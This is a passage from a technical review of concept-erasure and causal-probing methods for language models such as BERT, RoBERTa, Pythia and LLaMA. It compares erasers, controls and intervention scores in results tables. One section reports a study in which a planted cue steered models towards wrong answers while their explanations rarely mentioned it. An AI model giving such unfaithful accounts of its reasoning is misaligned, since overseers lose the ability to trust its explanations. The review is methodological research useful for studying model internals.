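Elazar and colleagues based their conclusions about BERT on a single eraser, INLP, which they compared mainly with deleting random directions. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with erasers that delete far fewer directions, and designed checks for errors that random deletion can't reveal. Removing part-of-speech information with these other erasers still makes BERT worse at predicting words, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

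### BERT with mean projection and LEACE

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran amnesic probing on BERT with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They tested only dependency relations and fine and coarse part of speech because they could not obtain the data for the other three properties. For mean projection, they used one direction per class, the difference between the mean of that class and the mean of all other words. They measured word accuracy after each erasure, after deleting an equal number of random directions, and after restoring the correct label.

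The results below are for the unmasked setting, where BERT predicted 94.1 percent of words correctly before any erasure.

| Property | Eraser | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | After random deletion | After returning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
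| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Removing dependency relations with INLP gives no evidence that BERT uses them, because random deletion did more damage. Removing them with mean projection or LEACE does, with losses of 14.6 and 7.3 points respectively, compared with less than half a point for random deletion.

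A repeat with the same eraser, INLP, did not reproduce the original finding for fine part of speech. Elazar and colleagues had measured 12 percent accuracy after INLP and 56 percent after random deletion. In the repeat, INLP needed to remove 765 directions instead of 585. That left only 3 of the 768 dimensions, so random deletion reduced accuracy to 4.9 percent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in training INLP's probes. Repeats with mean projection and LEACE did reproduce the finding.

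Removing coarse part of speech caused a loss with every eraser, but the size of the loss varied. It was 32 points in the original study, 21 in the repeat with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Most of the original loss therefore came from deletions beyond what linear guardedness requires. Some of these deletions may have removed further part-of-speech information in nonlinear form, but they also removed much other information.

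Even between the two newer erasers, the measured effects differ by a factor of almost two for coarse part of speech and dependency relations. Given the same data and labels, both erasers delete the same directions, so the difference comes from where they move the representations. Neither figure can be treated as the definitive effect of the property on BERT.

The ranking of the properties also changed. INLP reduced accuracy most when it removed dependency relations, while the other two erasers reduced it most when they removed fine part of speech. With each eraser, the largest drop came from the property that required removing the most directions, so the warning by Elazar and colleagues against ranking properties by importance still applies.

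The pattern was the same in the masked setting. INLP did less damage than random deletion for dependency relations and fine part of speech. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 48.6 percent with mean projection and to 50.4 percent with LEACE, while random deletion left it almost unchanged.

Accuracy also fell mainly on the same kinds of word as in the original study. In the unmasked setting, mean projection reduced accuracy on determiners from 88 to 21 percent and on conjunctions from 80 percent to zero, but on nouns only from 54 to 49 percent, and accuracy on verbs did not fall. These figures seem to rest on few examples, since every percentage for determiners is a multiple of 1/34. The narrower erasers make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they do not settle whether accuracy falls because BERT loses the part of speech itself or the information about word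 identity that goes with it.

The label-return control looks better with the newer erasers, but it is hard to interpret. Adding the labels required changing the output network, and with the changed network the erased models scored below 6 percent without labels. After mean projection for coarse part of speech, for example, accuracy without labels was 0.2 percent with the changed network and 86.9 percent in the main test. The rise to 96.8 percent with labels therefore does not measure how much the label alone contributes. All the reported figures come from a single run.

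### When random deletion is too easy a test

Deleting 12 random directions lowered BERT's score by less than 0.2 points. Almost any eraser that affects something important would lower it more, so more precise erasers pass the random-direction control more easily. Rozanova and colleagues noticed the same problem with properties that have few values, for which INLP deletes few directions.

A stricter control is to repeat the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this control to study how language models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. The experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used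 the cue.

Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that encode which option the cue named, edited the representations along them, and measured how far the first word of the explanation moved towards what a different cue would produce. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95 percent of the variation that the cue caused in new examples. Editing along them had a larger effect than editing along random directions drawn to match the data's covariance. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The study required a share below half, so the result failed, although it would have passed if the random directions had been the only control.

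The scrambled fit probably does so well because it uses the same differences between pairs of representations, so it still picks up changes caused by the cue. This kind of control detects effects of the fitting procedure but not of correlated features, because a scrambled label isn't correlated with any feature.

Eftekharizadeh also recorded how far each edit moved the representations, because edits along different directions can differ greatly in size. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, one edit passed the scrambled-label test, but the edit and its control moved the representations by different amounts, which weakens the result.

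### Erasing at every layer

An erasure at one layer may fail because later layers restore the information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a probe to detect memorised text in the small language model Pythia-70M and projected out the probe's direction at layer 4. The probe's signal fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer but had partly recovered by layer 6, and the model still reproduced the text.

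The choice of eraser also affects which layer seems to matter most for BERT's use of part of speech. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part of speech from one layer at a time. The LEACE method had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The original study was similar and also used INLP, but its largest effect for unmasked words was at layer 11.

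Belrose and colleagues then designed *concept scrubbing*, which erases a concept from every layer:

1. Record the representations that enter the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the erased representations through the layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE eraser to what enters the next layer.
4. Repeat until the last layer.

The order matters because each erasure changes the representations that later layers receive. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited model might not match the changed representations, so the concept could remain.

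They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models, using labels from an automatic tagger. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested the models on another four million. In one comparison, they deleted random directions at every layer, drawing new ones for each batch of text. In another, they used SAL, which also achieves linear guardedness but, unlike LEACE, does not adjust for correlations between the numbers in the representation.

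The table gives each model's prediction loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No erasure | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
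| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take these losses as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They add that they would have overestimated the effect if they had used only SAL, because SAL does more damage to other features.

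The last column also gives reason to doubt some of the LEACE results. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor with no access to context. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use topic, spelling and nearby words, so scrubbing probably did wider damage to these three. The LLaMA results are more credible, since those models' loss stayed well below the frequency predictor's. Even in the LLaMA models, though, part of speech is correlated with word identity, and scrubbing removes the shared information at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts, with measures that show whether behaviour changes in the expected way.

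### Keeping only the probe's directions

Erasing too little produces the opposite mistake. One RoBERTa model hardly changed when Rozanova and colleagues deleted the directions for the two features that determine the answer, or even for the answer itself (see the phrase-boundary discussion). When they removed the answer label from all five models, the fall in probe accuracy was a poor guide to the effect on behaviour.

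| Model and training data | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Task accuracy before | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 78.1% | 40.6% | 79.8% | −1.6 points |
| RoBERTa, double fine-tuning | 82.8% | 57.9% | 80.2% | −16.5 points |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 73.6% | 58.3% | 57.4% | +0.1 points |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 47.1% | 47.4% | 45.9% | 0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 42.4% | 42.2% | 49.4% | 0 |

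In the first model, probe accuracy fell by 37 points and task performance by less than 2. In the second, probe accuracy fell by only 25 points, but task performance fell by more than 16. INLP barely changed probe accuracy in the two BERT models, so their unchanged behaviour is not evidence of whether they use the concept.

Some deletions improved the weaker models. Removing the relation between the two phrases raised the third RoBERTa model's accuracy by 9 points, and removing both features together raised one BERT model's accuracy by almost 14. A researcher who looks only for a fall in accuracy would miss these gains.

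Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little. They discount nonlinear copies of the concept because the classifier's last layer is linear, but this argument can fail when a classifier has three or more classes, as natural language inference models usually do.

Their reverse test, mnestic probing, uses the same matrix P that INLP produces. Amnesic probing passes Px to the classifier, while mnestic probing passes the part that P removes, (I − P)x, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a network stores the answer in both a linear and a nonlinear copy and can use either. Deleting the linear copy does not change its answers, so amnesic probing suggests that the network does not use that copy. Mnestic probing keeps only the linear copy, and if the network still answers correctly, that copy is at least sufficient.

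Accuracy rose as sharply with the first few directions for the two features combined as with those for the answer label, and almost as sharply with those for the relation between the phrases. Accuracy did not rise much faster with the directions for the context feature, which determines whether the inference reverses, than with other directions from the representation. The test therefore supports a role for the phrase relation but does not settle whether the context feature plays one.

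Adding any direction tends to raise accuracy, so a mnestic result needs to be compared with results from many random subspaces of the same size. The test also keeps any correlated features that the probe found. Even if a network can answer using only a few directions, it may normally rely on others.

### Scoring completeness and selectivity together

Erasing too much and erasing too little call for different remedies, so it helps to measure both in the same experiment. Canby and colleagues combine completeness C and selectivity S into one score, which they call reliability:

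R = 2CS / (C + S)

The score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and zero completeness, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

They compared two erasers against methods that change a concept's value, for example from singular to plural. For these methods, completeness is the probability that a separately trained probe assigns to the new value. The scores below are for subject number in BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting.

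| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the representation across INLP's decision boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Takes one step along a neural probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Takes several such steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

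AlterRep and INLP used the same linear classifiers, so better probes do not explain the gap between 0.83 and 0.46. Canby and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because AlterRep changes a subject's number, while INLP removes it. The checking probes were trained on many plural subjects but never on one without a number. The low scores are therefore partly a measurement problem, and they do not prove that INLP left most of the concept in place.

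No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the erasers did worst at almost every layer.

More reliable interventions generally changed BERT's choice of verb more. BERT chose the right form 98.6 percent of the time before any intervention and almost never after AlterRep. But this comparison favours the value-changing methods, because if a model uses subject number, a perfect swap makes it choose the wrong verb nearly every time, while a perfect erasure only reduces it to guessing.

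Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. On subject–verb agreement, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 in Llama and 0.49 in Pythia, where its selectivity fell to 0.32. A high score on BERT therefore does not guarantee a high score on other models. The study did not test erasers, so it is unknown whether they also rank last in these models.

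Their own method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), reached 0.87 and 0.89. It follows the gradient that raises the model's score for the target word, such as "lock", relative to its score for "locks", and uses no probe. This makes it effective for controlling the model's choice of verb but unsuitable for testing whether the model normally uses subject number to make that choice, because the edit pushes the model towards the other verb either way. A good reliability score shows that an edit changed what probes read and left another property alone, but the resulting change in behaviour is not always informative.

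### Deleting a value and swapping it

Researchers can also take the new value from a real input. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on a second input, copy one part of the resulting representation into the first run, and check whether the output changes accordingly. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), this swap tests whether that part of the representation plays a proposed causal role, while concept erasure concerns whether a property remains recoverable.

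*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on such swaps. For the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", researchers replace the supposed continent feature with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The feature passes the *Cause* test if the model then answers "Asia". It passes the *Isolate* test if the same swap in "People in Paris speak" leaves the answer as "French". The final score is the average of the two, so a swap that changes nothing can still get 0.5, and it is safer to read the two scores separately.

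These scores come from the model's answers and need no further probes. They also allow a direct comparison with erasure, because researchers can swap values along the directions that an eraser would delete. Huang and colleagues did this with directions from an adversarial linear eraser of the same kind as RLACE.

Swapping and deleting the same direction can give opposite results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a model in which a score decides between two outputs. Suppose a direction has the value a in the current input and a′ in the input used for the swap, and contributes to the score with weight β. Swapping changes the score by β(a′ − a) and deleting changes it by −βa, so the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other.

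For example, let β be 1, and suppose the model changes its answer when the score falls from 1 to below 0.

| Value in current input | Value in other input | Score after deletion | Score after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | −2.0 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the two inputs differ greatly along the direction, and the swap changes the answer. Deletion does not, because the current value is close to zero. In the second row, the inputs hardly differ, but deletion changes the answer because it removes a large value that both share. A researcher who relied on deletion would miss an effect in the first case and overestimate one in the second.

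LEACE reduces the second problem because it adds the overall mean back after erasing. Like INLP, mean projection without centring also deletes what all inputs have in common, which may be one reason it did more damage than LEACE in BERT.

Swapping can mislead in the same way as erasure when the two inputs differ in more than the concept. If the chosen directions also contain a correlated feature, the swap copies that feature's value too. This can happen when the donor is an unrelated sentence, but not with pairs such as "The boy…" and "The boys…", which differ only in number.

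### Edits that change behaviour without removing information

Some edits look like erasure but remove nothing. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied one built from a *conceptor*, a soft filter fitted to representations that express a trait such as flattery or humour. Its complement shrinks the directions in which those representations vary most. A direction with variance λ is multiplied by

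1 / (1 + α²λ)

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.05, a direction with a variance of 400 shrinks to half its length. The factor never reaches zero, so the map is invertible, and a linear probe can compensate by using larger weights along the shrunken directions. If A is the edit's matrix, a probe with weights w on the original representation gives the same scores as one with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw on the edited one, apart from a constant that its offset can absorb.

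Razdan and Balamurugan trained new probes on edited representations from three language models and seven traits, then tested them on new questions.

| Edit | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| Conceptor complement | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| LEACE, one direction | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Random deletion, one direction | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 | 0.752 |
| Random deletion, 20 directions | 0.891 | 0.927 |

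The probes stayed above 0.5 after LEACE because its guarantee covers only the examples used to fit it, and each eraser had just 120.

The conceptor filter changed what the models wrote. The full edit applies this filter and also doubles each representation's distance from the average for the trait. Razdan and Balamurugan compared it with an otherwise identical edit without the filter, using the same prompts and random seeds. The text differed in 285 of 480 pairs, but the average trait scores did not differ reliably for any combination of model and trait.

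A model's later layers keep their old weights after an edit, so changing a feature's size or position can change their output, whereas a new probe can be trained to compensate. Suppose the concept p and another feature m are each +1 or −1, and a frozen classifier outputs the sign of m + 2p, which always matches p. If an edit shrinks p to a tenth of its size, the classifier outputs the sign of m + 0.2p, which always matches m, so its answer flips whenever p and m disagree. A new probe can still recover p perfectly. The flip shows that the classifier responds to p, but not that the edit removed p.

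The same edit can also completely hide a classifier's use of p. A classifier that answers by the sign of p alone gives the same answers after p is shrunk, because the sign doesn't change. A researcher who mistook this edit for removal would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use p.

Razdan and Balamurugan's study shows why researchers need to train new probes after an edit. Shrinking or shifting a feature can lower the score of the old probe, whose weights are fixed, without deleting the feature. They did not generate any text after applying LEACE or INLP, so the study does not show how removal affects these models' behaviour.

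### Which check catches which error

| Check | Error it catches | Study that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the experiment with an eraser that deletes fewer directions, over several runs | Mistaking general damage, or one unstable run, for use of the concept | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
| Fit the same eraser to scrambled labels and compare the sizes of the edits | Crediting the concept with an effect of the fitting procedure or of a larger edit | Eftekharizadeh |
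| Erase at every layer | Concluding that a model does not use a concept that later layers have restored | Belrose and colleagues |
| Compare the damaged model with a predictor that ignores context | Mistaking a general collapse for reliance on one concept | Belrose and colleagues |
| Erase the correct answer itself | Trusting an eraser that is too weak to affect behaviour | Rozanova and colleagues |
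| Keep only the probe's directions | Dismissing directions that are sufficient for the task because the model has other copies | Rozanova and colleagues |
| Score completeness and selectivity with separately trained probes | Overlooking what the eraser left behind, or its damage to another known property | Canby and colleagues |
| Swap in the value from an input that differs only in the concept | Mistaking the loss of a value that all inputs share for an effect of the concept | *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* |
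| Train a new probe after the edit | Mistaking a rescaled feature for a deleted one | Razdan and Balamurugan |
| Repeat the edit without its fitted part | Crediting that part with an effect of the rest of the edit | Razdan and Balamurugan |

With most of these checks, researchers can still mistake a correlated feature for the concept. A swap between inputs that differ only in the concept avoids this error. Where such pairs do not exist, researchers can use clean classifiers or the spuriousness score to look for the error.
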